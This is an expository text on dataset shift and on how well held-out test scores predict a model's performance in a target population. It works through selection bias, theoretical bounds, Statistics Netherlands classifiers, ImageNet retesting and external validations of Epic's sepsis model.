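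Selection is another cause. Suppose that the training data come from the target distribution but that each unit has some chance of being recorded, and let $v = 1$ if it is. Then

$$P_{tr}(x, y) = \frac{P(v = 1 \mid x, y)}{P(v = 1)}\,P(x, y).$$

If the chance of being recorded depends only on the features, the result is covariate shift. If it depends only on the outcome, the result is label shift. If it depends on the outcome even among units with the same features, the training data show the wrong relation between features and outcome. For example, suppose 10 per cent of loan applicants with certain recorded features would default. Loan officers, who also meet the applicants, turn away half of the future defaulters and nobody else. For every 100 such applicants, the bank's records then show 5 defaults among 95 loans, or 5.3 per cent, and a model trained on them will underestimate the risk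 of the next applicant with those features by almost half. Storkey gives simpler examples. A street survey misses people who have trouble walking, and a team that discards illegible characters from a handwriting dataset may discard some letters more often than others.

Incomplete coverage is the extreme form of selection, in which some kinds of unit have no chance of being recorded. The model's predictions for those units depend entirely on how it extends patterns learnt from other units. The model of innovative companies had this problem because its training examples came from a survey that covers only firms with ten or more workers. It still recognised small innovative firms, including startups. The survey had no such firms to test on, so the statisticians could only learn this by checking small firms' websites by hand.

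Developers also create label shift on purpose. When a class is rare, a random sample contains few examples of it, so they often build a training set with equal numbers of each class. *Inferring network traffic from sensors without a sampling design*, a study of road sensors at Statistics Netherlands, reports that balancing the classes improved results on balanced test sets but hampered inference to the whole population. Storkey notes that some practitioners skip the correction for balancing because the uncorrected classifier seems to work better. Skipping it can be sensible when missing a rare case is much worse than a false alarm, although the class ratio is then an unstated estimate of how much worse, and the uncorrected classifier is still unsuitable for counting the rare cases.

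### Models that change what they predict

A model can also cause the shift, for example when people respond strategically to its predictions. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) lists such behaviour as a threat to reliability, alongside changes in the population.

People may change their features to get a more favourable prediction. If borrowers learn that a credit model favours people with several bank accounts, they can open more accounts without becoming any likelier to repay. The number of accounts then predicts repayment less well than it did in the training data. Spammers do the same when they remove words that a filter looks for. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Globerson and colleagues treat this as a game in which one player builds a classifier and the other deletes the features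 whose loss would harm it most. Their classifier, built for the worst deletion, did better than a standard one when they deleted features from test data.

Decisions based on a prediction may also change the outcome. Suppose patients with certain features have a 20 per cent chance of returning to hospital within a month. The model predicts this correctly, nurses telephone every such patient, and the calls halve the risk. The hospital's records now show 10 per cent, so the model appears to predict twice as many returns as occur. If the developers retrain it on the new records, it predicts a 10 per cent risk for these patients, the nurses stop calling, and the rate rises back to 20 per cent. Decisions can also make a wrong prediction look correct. Coston and colleagues point out that models of reoffending often learn from records of re-arrest. If police watch the people whom a model rates as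 risky, they will arrest more of them, and the records will seem to confirm the model even if those people commit no more crimes than others.

In performative prediction, the target distribution depends on the model in use, so one can write it as $P_f$, and the loss that matters is $R_{P_f}(f)$. Suppose a hospital's nurses use a model's predictions to decide which patients to call. Each patient has one outcome if the nurses call and another if they do not, and the model affects which one the hospital observes. The definition of a finite population, in which each unit has one fixed outcome, therefore fits poorly. A test on past records cannot measure $R_{P_f}(f)$, however large and random the sample, because those records date from before the hospital used the model. The hospital could learn more from a trial in which nurses see the predictions for a random half of patients.

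### When the relation holds and the model still fails

The distance that Puts and colleagues use to compare the two populations measures only differences in $P(Y \mid X)$, so it is zero under pure covariate shift. The model's error can still rise. One reason, though not the only one, is that the target may contain more units that are hard to predict, such as the shipyards in the turnover example.

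Suppose the outcome is exactly the square of the feature, $y = x^2$, in every population, and a developer fits a straight line by least squares. If the training features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is $x - \tfrac{1}{6}$, and its mean squared error is $1/180$, or about 0.006. If the target features are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the same line has a mean squared error of 1.34, 241 times as large. At $x = 2$ it predicts 1.83 when the outcome is 4. A different straight line, $3x - \tfrac{13}{6}$, would have a mean squared error of $1/180$ on the target, but the developer had no reason to choose it from the training data.

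The usual reference for this effect is Hidetoshi Shimodaira's paper *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, from 2000. Covariate shift biases the fit when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation. If some setting $\theta^*$ does reproduce it, the shift does no harm once there are enough training data. Tian (2024) gives a short proof in lecture notes. Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to outcome $y$. At every value of $x$,

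$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(Y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta}(Y \mid x)\big] = D_{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \ge 0,$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. The true parameters are therefore best at each $x$ separately, and so they are best for any mix of inputs. When no parameters are best everywhere, the fit is a compromise, and the compromise depends on how common each input was in training. Developers can weight the training data to favour inputs that are common in the target, which is a remedy for later.

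Storkey doubts that covariate shift needs special treatment. He thinks that when a straight line fits badly, the remedy is a model flexible enough to follow the curve, and that weighting only saves computation by letting a simple model fit the region that matters. This is right in principle for models that describe only $P(Y \mid X)$, though he shows that the support vector machine, a common classifier, is not such a model. It is hard to rely on in practice. A flexible model that follows $x^2$ closely between 0 and 1 may predict anything between 1 and 2, because no training point constrains it there. And with thousands of features and a few hundred examples, nobody can check that a model can represent the true relation.

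Puts and colleagues address these problems elsewhere in their framework, where they count the model's assumptions and the gaps in the training frame as separate sources of error. But even when the two versions of $P(Y \mid X)$ are close, one also needs to compare the inputs to tell whether a model will carry over to the target population.

### Limits on the damage

When the loss lies between 0 and 1, the gap between the two mean losses has a simple limit:

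$$\big|R_P(f) - R_{P_{tr}}(f)\big| \le \mathrm{TV}(P_{tr}, P) = \sup_A \big|P(A) - P_{tr}(A)\big|.$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event $A$. The mean loss rises most when the model has loss 1 on every case that is more likely under $P$ and loss 0 on every case that is less likely. The rise then equals the total variation distance, which is the total extra probability on the likelier cases. If the distance is 0.05, a model that errs on 3 per cent of cases under the training distribution errs on at most 8 per cent under the target distribution.

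The upper limit on target error, which is the test error plus the total variation distance, is often too loose to use. Under pure label shift with two classes, that distance is the change in the frequency of either class. If half the training set is positive but only 0.22 per cent of the target population is, the distance is 0.498, and a test error of 18 per cent gives a limit of 68 per cent. But a classifier that errs on 18 per cent of positives and 18 per cent of negatives has an overall error of 18 per cent whatever the class frequencies.

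The distance is also very hard to estimate. Two samples of website texts will hardly ever contain the same text twice, so a direct comparison of the samples suggests a distance of 1 even if both came from the same distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced it with a distance that counts only the differences that matter to the kind of model in use. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of yes-or-no classifiers from which the developer chooses. For every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

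$$R_P(h) \le R_{P_{tr}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda.$$

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the pair disagrees on training inputs and how often it disagrees on target inputs. It is zero if the inputs change without changing any pair's disagreement rate. The quantity $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of error rates on the two distributions that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves.

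The advantage is that one can estimate the divergence without knowing any outcomes in the target population. For a closely related divergence, Ben-David and colleagues label every training input 0 and every target input 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does little better than guessing, the two sets of inputs are similar in the ways that kind of classifier can detect.

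The theorem also needs an allowance for sampling error. For linear classifiers on nine features, this is about 20 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, even with 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution. The bigger problem is $\lambda$, which nobody can compute without outcomes from the target. Ben-David's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* gives an extreme example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the outcome depends on the hundredth decimal digit. All the training inputs have outcome 1 and all the target inputs have outcome 0. No threshold classifier can tell the two sets of inputs apart, so the divergence is zero. The rule "always predict 1" is perfect in training and always wrong on the target, although the relation between input and outcome is the same in both. The theorem still holds because $\lambda$ equals 1, but that makes the bound useless.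 Unlabelled inputs can reveal that a target differs from the training data, but finding no difference doesn't show that a classifier will work on the target.

More training data do not remove the gap either. Masiha, Gohari and colleagues (2022), in *Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification*, bound the expected difference between a model's loss on the target distribution and its loss on its own training data. For a loss between 0 and 1 their bound becomes

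$$\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{2} + \frac{r}{2n}},$$

where $\gamma$ limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training and target distributions, $n$ is the number of training examples and $r$ measures how much the fitted model depends on the particular examples. As $n$ grows, the bound falls towards $\sqrt{\gamma/2}$ and stops there. With $\gamma = 0.02$ that is 10 percentage points. Masiha and colleagues conclude that the value of further training examples declines once $r/n$ is about as small as $\gamma$.

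### Selection from a finite population

These limits concern two distributions. When the data come from the target population itself but were not sampled at random, an exact formula gives the difference between the sample average and the finite population average of any quantity. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives this formula without assuming an underlying distribution. Applied to a model's loss, it gives the difference between a test score and the model's mean loss on $U$.

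As before, $I_i$ is 1 for units in the test data and 0 for the rest, and $L_i$ is the loss on unit $i$. Choose one of the $N$ units with equal probability, and write $I$ and $L$ for its values. The average loss over the $n$ test units is $\mathbb{E}[IL]/\mathbb{E}[I]$, so

$$\hat R - R_U = \frac{\mathbb{E}[IL]}{\mathbb{E}[I]} - \mathbb{E}[L] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(I, L)}{\mathbb{E}[I]} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\;\sigma,$$

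where $\rho$ is the correlation between $I$ and $L$ across the population, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the losses. If $f$ is the fraction of the population in the data, the square root is Meng's $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. The formula is plain algebra and assumes nothing about how the units got into the data, except that the recorded values are right.

With random sampling, $\rho$ is zero on average and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{N-1}$. Substituting that value gives the variance $S^2(1/n - 1/N)$ derived earlier for a random test sample. Without random sampling, $\rho$ need not shrink as the population grows.

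Meng's main example is the American presidential election of 2016. Data from a large election survey suggested a correlation of about $-0.005$ between saying that one would vote for Donald Trump and being in the data. Reports from 1 per cent of eligible voters would be about 2.3 million records. With $\rho = 0.005$ and a fraction of 1 per cent, the error is $0.005 \times \sqrt{99} \approx 0.05$ standard deviations. A random sample has a typical error of that size when it contains

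$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{1}{\rho^2}\cdot\frac{n}{N-n} = \frac{1}{0.000025 \times 99} \approx 400$$

people. The 2.3 million records are worth about 400 random ones.

The same numbers apply to a test score. Suppose a model errs on 10 per cent of a population of 230 million, so $\sigma = 0.3$, and the developers test it on a pool of 2.3 million records with $\rho = -0.005$. The error rate in the pool is 8.5 per cent. The usual standard error is 0.02 points, so the developers will be very confident in a figure that is wrong by 1.5 points, or about 76 standard errors. Only slight selection is needed to produce this error, since a unit the model gets wrong has a 0.85 per cent chance of being in the pool, compared with 1.02 per cent for a unit it gets right. A pool of complete records could easily have such a bias, because models tend to do better on those records.

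The error, measured in standard errors, is $\rho\sqrt{N-1}$, so the same correlation is much more serious in a large population. Meng calls this the law of large populations. In a population of 10,000 businesses, $\rho = 0.005$ shifts the score by half a standard error, which hardly matters.

The formula also describes how selection affects model fitting. If the office does not randomly sample the training businesses for its regression tree from the target population, the tree's prediction for each group is off by the correlation within that group between a business's turnover and its presence in the data, multiplied by the same two factors.

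The correlation cannot be estimated from the selected data, because everyone in them has $I_i = 1$. Meng could calculate it for the election only because the votes were counted afterwards, and he suggests using such values as a guide to later elections. For a model, the equivalent is to check outcomes later in the whole population or a random sample of it. The formula does not apply to training data from another year or country, because those data contain no units of $U$.

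### A detector of online platforms

Statistics Netherlands met several of these problems at once when it tried to count the country's online platforms, businesses whose websites bring together groups of users such as buyers and sellers. The business register has no category for them. Daas, Hassink and Klijs (2023), in *On the Validity of Using Webpage Texts to Identify the Target Population*, describe a classifier meant to find them from their websites. Experts collected 590 platforms and 303 similar businesses that were not platforms, and the statisticians added 287 other non-platforms chosen at random from the register. Removing websites without usable text left 1,138, half of them platforms. The statisticians trained a support vector machine on 80 per cent of these websites, and it classified 82 per cent of the rest correctly.

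The later estimate was that only 0.22 per cent of Dutch businesses with a website are platforms. Assume that the detector recognises 82 per cent of platforms (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 82 per cent of other businesses (its specificity). Among 100,000 websites there are 220 platforms, of which it flags 180. It also flags 18 per cent of the 99,780 others, which is 17,960. The share of flagged websites that are platforms is

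$$\frac{180}{180 + 17{,}960} \approx 0.01.$$

On a balanced test set, 82 per cent of the flagged websites would be platforms. Overall accuracy is 82 per cent on both the test set and the target population, so it does not reveal the problem. An office that counted the flagged websites would report more than 18,000 platforms instead of 220.

The real detector did somewhat better than this. It flagged 41,811 of 594,574 websites, or 7 per cent, rather than 18 per cent. This is lower than its test results allow. It had a sensitivity of 79 per cent on the test set, and 84 per cent of the websites that it flagged there were platforms, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of non-platforms. One can try to work back from the share of flagged websites, $q$, to the share of platforms, $\pi$. With sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$,

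$$q = s\,\pi + (1 - c)(1 - \pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{q - (1 - c)}{s + c - 1}.$$

With $q = 0.07$, $s = 0.79$ and $c = 0.85$, the formula gives about minus 12 per cent, which is impossible. It assumes pure label shift, in which non-platforms look the same in the test set and in the register. Here they differed because the experts had chosen more than half of the test set's non-platforms for their resemblance to platforms. If the detector wrongly flagged 7 per cent of ordinary websites and 22 per cent of the lookalikes, it would flag about 15 per cent of the test set's non-platforms, as it did in the test.

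Daas and colleagues then checked random samples of 50 websites in each range of scores and found no platforms among those that the detector scored below 0.8. They raised the threshold to 0.8, which left 9,129 websites, and sent a questionnaire to 4,385 organisations behind them. Of the 2,631 organisations outside the training data that gave usable answers, 76.9 per cent said they were not platforms. The experts rechecked 100 of these and judged about a fifth to be platforms, which would lower the share of false positives to about 61 per cent. Organisations that said no could skip the rest of the questionnaire, so some may have said no to save time.

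If the classes themselves look the same in training and in the target, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction for the class ratio. The odds that a unit with features $x$ is positive are the ratio $P(x \mid Y=1)/P(x \mid Y=0)$ multiplied by the odds of a positive in the population. The ratio is the same in both populations, so dividing one equation by the other removes it:

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x)}{P(Y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P_{tr}(Y=1 \mid x)}{P_{tr}(Y=0 \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_{tr}/(1-\pi_{tr})},$$

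where $\pi_{tr}$ is the share of positives in the training data. With $\pi_{tr} = 0.5$ and $\pi = 0.0022$, the correction multiplies the odds by 0.0022. A website with a training probability of 0.9 has a real probability of 2 per cent, and one with 0.99 has 18 per cent. The training probability has to exceed 0.9978 before a website is more likely than not to be a platform.

Gubbels, Puts and Daas (2024), in *Bias Correction in Machine Learning-based Classification of Rare Events*, tested a correction of this kind on a new detector, a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Platforms made up 30 per cent of its training examples, and this time all the non-platforms were randomly sampled from the register. The evaluation covered 69 platforms, and the published bias figures imply a total of about 30,000 websites.

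| Method | Estimated number of platforms (actual: 69) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels | 2,991 | 90.1% |
| Uncorrected probabilities | 7,657 | 90.1% |
| Probabilities calibrated for the class ratio | 637 | 98.5% |
| Calibrated probabilities from an ensemble of up to ten models | 306 | 99.3% |

Correcting for the class ratio reduced the estimate from 7,657 to 637, so most of the excess came from how the developers had built the training set. The accuracy figures mean little here, because a rule that calls no website a platform would be right 99.8 per cent of the time, more often than any of the four methods.

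The corrections improved the counts but apparently lowered balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Gubbels and colleagues report it as 0.761 for the calibrated model and 0.6275 for the ensemble. If these figures refer to the same websites as the accuracies, the calibrated model recognised about 37 of the 69 platforms and the ensemble about 18. For the uncorrected model they report 0.0907, which is impossible alongside an accuracy of 90.1 per cent. A value of 0.907 would fit, and would mean that the model recognised about 63 platforms. Calibration lowers the scores, so fewer platforms pass the threshold. An office that wants a total should use the calibrated probabilities, but one that wants a list of businesses to survey may prefer a lower threshold, despite more false alarms.

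Even the ensemble's estimate is more than four times too high. The excess of 237 platforms is an average error of less than one percentage point in each website's probability, but the true average probability is only 0.23 per cent. Gubbels and colleagues suggest using more models and making the training websites more representative. Correcting for prevalence cannot remove the remaining error, because the correction assumes that the platforms in the training data resemble those in the register. Experts collected the training platforms by hand, so there is no guarantee of that resemblance.

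## What does a held-out test score say about the target population?

The platform detector correctly classified 82 per cent of held-out websites, which came from a random split of the developers' own dataset. It still flagged tens of thousands of ordinary businesses.

Such a split gives every example the same chance of ending up in the test part, so whatever shaped the dataset shapes both parts alike. If half the examples are platforms, about half the test sample will be platforms too. If an annotator always mislabels one kind of website, the model learns the mistake in training, and the test then counts the same mistake as a correct answer. The developers fitted $f$ without the test sample, so its average loss $\hat R$ there has the expected value

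$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R \mid f] = R_{P_{tr}}(f).$$

The target distribution $P$ does not appear in this equation. A random split does detect overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples because it has learned patterns that occur in them by chance. A program that memorised every training website with its label would be perfect in training and useless on the held-out part. A good held-out score rules this out, so it is evidence of internal validity.

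### What cross-validation estimates

A single split leaves a small test sample, and the score depends on which examples happen to be in it. Cross-validation uses every example for testing. The developer divides the data into $K$ parts, $F_1, \dots, F_K$, and for each part fits a model $f^{(-k)}$ to all the others:

$$\hat R_{CV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i \in F_k} \ell\big(f^{(-k)}(x_i), y_i\big).$$

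Example $i$ in part $F_k$ was not used to fit $f^{(-k)}$, so its expected loss is that model's mean loss under $P_{tr}$. With 1,000 examples and ten parts, cross-validation therefore estimates the average error, under the training distribution, of models fitted to 900 examples. This estimate describes the fitting procedure more than any one model. Developers usually refit the model to all the data before using it, so the model in use differs slightly from the ones that produced the score. Puts and colleagues describe the same refitting step after an ordinary split.

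*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) classifies cross-validation as internal validation because all the folds come from the same source. Repeating cross-validation a hundred times with new shuffles makes the estimate of $R_{P_{tr}}$ steadier, but it cannot reveal problems that all the folds share, such as a class ratio that differs from the target population's, a gap in the sampling frame or an outdated relation between inputs and labels.

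Cross-validation can give misleading scores even for $P_{tr}$ when examples are related. Suppose a dataset holds ten scans of each patient. Splitting the scans at random will put scans of the same patient in both the training and test data, and a model that recognises the patient will score better than it would on new patients. Keeping each patient's scans together removes this advantage. The split also determines which population the score describes. Leaving out a whole hospital at a time, for example, estimates the error at a new hospital, provided that new hospitals come from the same distribution as those in the data.

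### Creative and innovative businesses

Statisticians in the Netherlands wanted to identify creative businesses in Eindhoven from the text of their websites. Local experts supplied 110 positive examples. For negative examples, the statisticians drew random websites from the business register, reasoning that few would be creative. This approach is known as positive and unlabelled learning. After some trial and error, their model reached 86 per cent accuracy on its test set.

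They then applied it to the whole population of websites and read 370 of those with relatively high scores. Only 52 per cent belonged to the creative industry, which leaves about 178 false positives. The test was easier than this task because it compared the experts' choices with random businesses, such as garages, whose websites look nothing like a design studio's. Businesses with similar websites, such as shops that sell designer furniture, are harder to tell apart from the creative industry. A small random sample will contain few of them, but when every website is ranked, they collect near the top.

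The statisticians combined the 370 websites, now correctly labelled, with the experts' 110 and new random websites, and fitted a second model to them. Its test accuracy was 85 per cent, one point lower than the first model's. In the population, its scores formed three groups, with averages of about 0, 0.1 and 1. The statisticians read random samples from each group and found that 2, 40 and 87 per cent of the websites, respectively, were creative.

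The share of genuine creative businesses among high scorers rose from 52 to 87 per cent, while the test score barely changed. Part of the rise may come from a stricter definition of a high score, since the 370 were only "relatively high-scoring". The test score probably didn't reflect the improvement because the test had changed along with the model. The new pool contained the 178 or so lookalikes, so a model that scored 85 per cent on the second test may well be better than one that scored 86 per cent on the first. The 2 per cent of the lowest group that were creative also matter if the aim is to count businesses. If 10,000 websites scored near zero, about 200 of them would be creative, nearly twice as many as the experts listed.

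Statisticians trained a model to detect innovative companies, using the websites of 3,340 innovative companies from a survey and 3,302 others. The model later lost accuracy several times, for different reasons.

| Model and test data | What had changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, test websites from the survey | nothing | up to 93% |
| New model, trained on 20,000 websites that the original model had labelled | source of the labels, mix of websites | 88% |
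| Original model, later copies of the same websites | date | fell fairly quickly |
| Model based on a large language model, copies from several dates | date | 86–87% |
| The same language-model-based model, new websites | websites | 72% |

Puts and colleagues attribute the fall from 93 to 88 per cent to labelling errors that build up when one model learns from another's output. This is plausible, but the second model also had a broader mix of websites, and the comparison does not separate the two changes. The second model may not even have been worse. Suppose the original model mislabelled 7 per cent of the 20,000 websites and the 88 per cent measures agreement with its labels. The second model then disagrees with 12 per cent of the labels. If those include all of the original's errors, the second model's error rate is 5 per cent. If it repeats all of those errors, its error rate is 19 per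 cent. People would have to check a sample of the websites by hand to find out which figure is closer.

The version based on a language model performed fairly well as the websites changed over time. Its fall to 72 per cent on new websites had another cause, presumably that those companies differed from the ones in its training data. Fixing the labels would not have helped with either problem.

### A test set built twice

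Held-out scores can also mislead when developers reuse the same test sample until their models fit it. Suppose developers compare twenty models on 1,000 test units, and each model has a true error rate of 10 per cent. If chance affected each score independently, the best-scoring model would look about 1.8 percentage points better than it is. Scores on the same units tend to be too high or too low together, which reduces the effect.

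ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, made it possible to check this, since researchers had compared image classifiers on its test set for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, built by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy dropped significantly on the new sets, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. If developers had been fitting their models to the old test set, recent models should have lost the most accuracy, because their developers had more time to adapt to it, but these models lost the least.

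The new photographs therefore seemed harder, even though they were collected by the same procedure. Engstrom and colleagues reported in 2020 that the way the test set was rebuilt explained much of the drop. The builders had asked several people whether each photograph showed the object named in its label, and matched new photographs to old ones by the share who said yes. That share is a noisy measure of how clear a photograph is. Suppose people recognise the object 90 per cent of the time in a clear photograph and 50 per cent of the time in an unclear one, and that clear photographs make up 90 per cent of the old test set but only half of the new candidates. Of the photographs that seven out of ten people approved, 18 per cent of the old ones would be unclear, compared with 67 per cent of the new candidates. Matching on the votes would therefore unintentionally produce a harder test set.

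The old score thus showed which model was better, but it poorly predicted accuracy on a slightly different set of photographs. Developers who only need to choose a model can therefore often rely on a held-out test. A larger change in the data can alter the ranking, though, as the two creative-industry models show.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, kills many hospital patients, but early treatment makes survival more likely. More than half of American hospitals use Epic Systems' software for patient records. Epic also sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not,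 so guessing would give 0.5.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in their hospital system. The AUROC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays. The model raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays and missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. About 12 per cent of its alerts were correct.

The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 combines a change of patients with a change in the definition of $Y$. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the second change in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learnt to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used criteria closer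 to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested one model on the same patients under three standard definitions of sepsis. They ran the second version of Epic's model, trained on records from their own hospitals around Boston, on 198,494 later visits to those hospitals, without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition. Under the definition used in training, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first order for a lactic acid test, an order that suggests a clinician already suspects sepsis. There was no similar drop when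 they kept only scores from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics.

The mix of patients also affects the score. By the same definition, the AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, compared with 0.89 overall. In about two thirds of all visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and it is easier to tell a septic inpatient from someone with a sprained ankle than from another very sick person. A hospital with many minor emergencies would therefore report a higher AUROC than a cancer centre, even if the model predicted equally well for any given patient. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study at nine hospitals, the first version did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

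Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters across four health systems. Each system had tuned the second version to its own past patients. The second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version, so this time the outside results were broadly similar to the developer's.

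Despite the improvement, it remains unclear how well the model works. Even at thresholds that caught only 60 per cent of sepsis cases, just 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. Clinicians also saw the alerts, which may have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was, although sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels. Every system had tuned the model, so the study gives no figure for hospitals that use it as delivered.

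Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned second version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when each stay counted once, and 0.62 when they assessed predictions hour by hour. The first method uses each patient's highest score. For septic patients it includes only the eight hours before onset, so earlier false alarms are not counted. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for those with it, so they had little time to cause a false alarm. The hour-by-hour assessment found 24 false alerts for every true one. The two AUROCs describe different finite populations, one of hospital stays and one of moments at which a nurse might see an alert. Wong and colleagues found a smaller gap, with 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions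 over a 12-hour horizon.

In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version and 95 used the second. In a 2026 meta-analysis of 22 outside tests of Epic's tools, the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies covered first-generation models and that hospitals can now adapt the current model to their own patients.

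### Testing on a different population

Puts and colleagues advise developers to split their data very carefully so that the training and test populations are identical, and also to test on a different part of the population. These recommendations serve different purposes, although they seem to conflict. A model could do badly on an outside sample because it overfit or because the populations differ. A random split measures $R_{P_{tr}}(f)$, which accounts for overfitting. Comparing that score with the one from an outside distribution $P'$ then estimates $R_{P'}(f) - R_{P_{tr}}(f)$.

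The obvious objection is that $P'$ is not $P$. A score from Michigan is what Michigan needs, but a small rural hospital may resemble Epic's original sites more closely than it resembles a large university hospital. Mindful Modeler's *No Free Dessert in Machine Learning* distinguishes three kinds of generalisation: from seen to unseen data, from training data to an application, and from a sample to a population. It argues that the second and third require extra assumptions. Testing on one outside site still requires such assumptions, because someone has to judge whether the site resembles the target.

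Testing at several outside sites is more informative because it shows how much the score varies between places. Within each of Wong and colleagues' four health systems, the 95 per cent interval for the AUROC extended about 0.01 either side of the estimate, but the standard deviation of the AUROC between systems was about 0.046. If the four were a random draw from a normal distribution of health systems, a 95 per cent prediction interval for a fifth would start at about 0.71, far below the AUROC at any of the four. That calculation is rough with so few sites, but the narrow intervals within sites clearly don't show how much the score could differ at a new one.

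External tests often use whatever data are available. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues reviewed external tests of intensive care models in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*. They found that AUROC fell by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies. They also found that the studies relied heavily on the same few datasets. Further tests on those datasets provide little evidence of how a model would perform at hospitals that never contributed to them.

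It helps to hold back data that differ from the training data in the way the target population will. This means holding back the most recent year if the model will be used on next year's patients, or whole hospitals if it will be used at a new hospital. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital check the model on its own patients, so that the model is tested at the hospital where it will be used.

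Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest deciding first where the model will be used. If it will stay in the hospitals that developed it, an outside site is only a probe, and a poor result there may be due to patients whom those hospitals rarely see. To allow for this, they give outside patients who resemble the developers' patients more weight. Let $R_m$ be the weighted loss, which is what the model would lose at the outside site if its patients had the same features as the developers' patients. The difference between the outside score and the internal one then has two parts:

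$$R_{P'} - R_{P_{tr}} = \big[R_{P'} - R_m\big] + \big[R_m - R_{P_{tr}}\big].$$

The bracket with $R_{P'}$ reflects the different mix of patients. The other bracket reflects a different relation between features and outcome, as long as the weights are accurate and the outside site has enough patients of every kind. The weights come from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild patient records. It rebuilds unfamiliar records poorly, so larger errors indicate a more unusual patient. Developers can send the network to other hospitals without sending any patient data.

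Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried this on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. They trained a model to predict death within 30 days on four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each hospital in turn. Their loss was the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. At four of the hospitals, the external score differed from the internal one. Weighting reduced or removed the difference at three of these, so most of it there came from the mix of patients. At every hospital, the model still did markedly worse on patients unlike those it was trained on. This matters a great deal to an outside hospital that wants to use the model on all its patients, but it would matter little to the hospitals that developed the model if they rarely see such patients and withhold predictions for them.

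The difference remained at Hospital 5, where the death rate was 2.7 per cent before weighting and 2.8 per cent after, compared with 3.4 per cent at the other four hospitals. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that patients with the same recorded features had a different chance of dying there than at the other hospitals. Treatment practice could be one reason, as surgeons at Hospital 5 reached the heart through the thigh in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 80 to 95 per cent elsewhere. If the other hospitals avoid the thigh only in patients with diseased arteries, the use of another route is a sign of high risk there but may indicate little about risk at Hospital 5.

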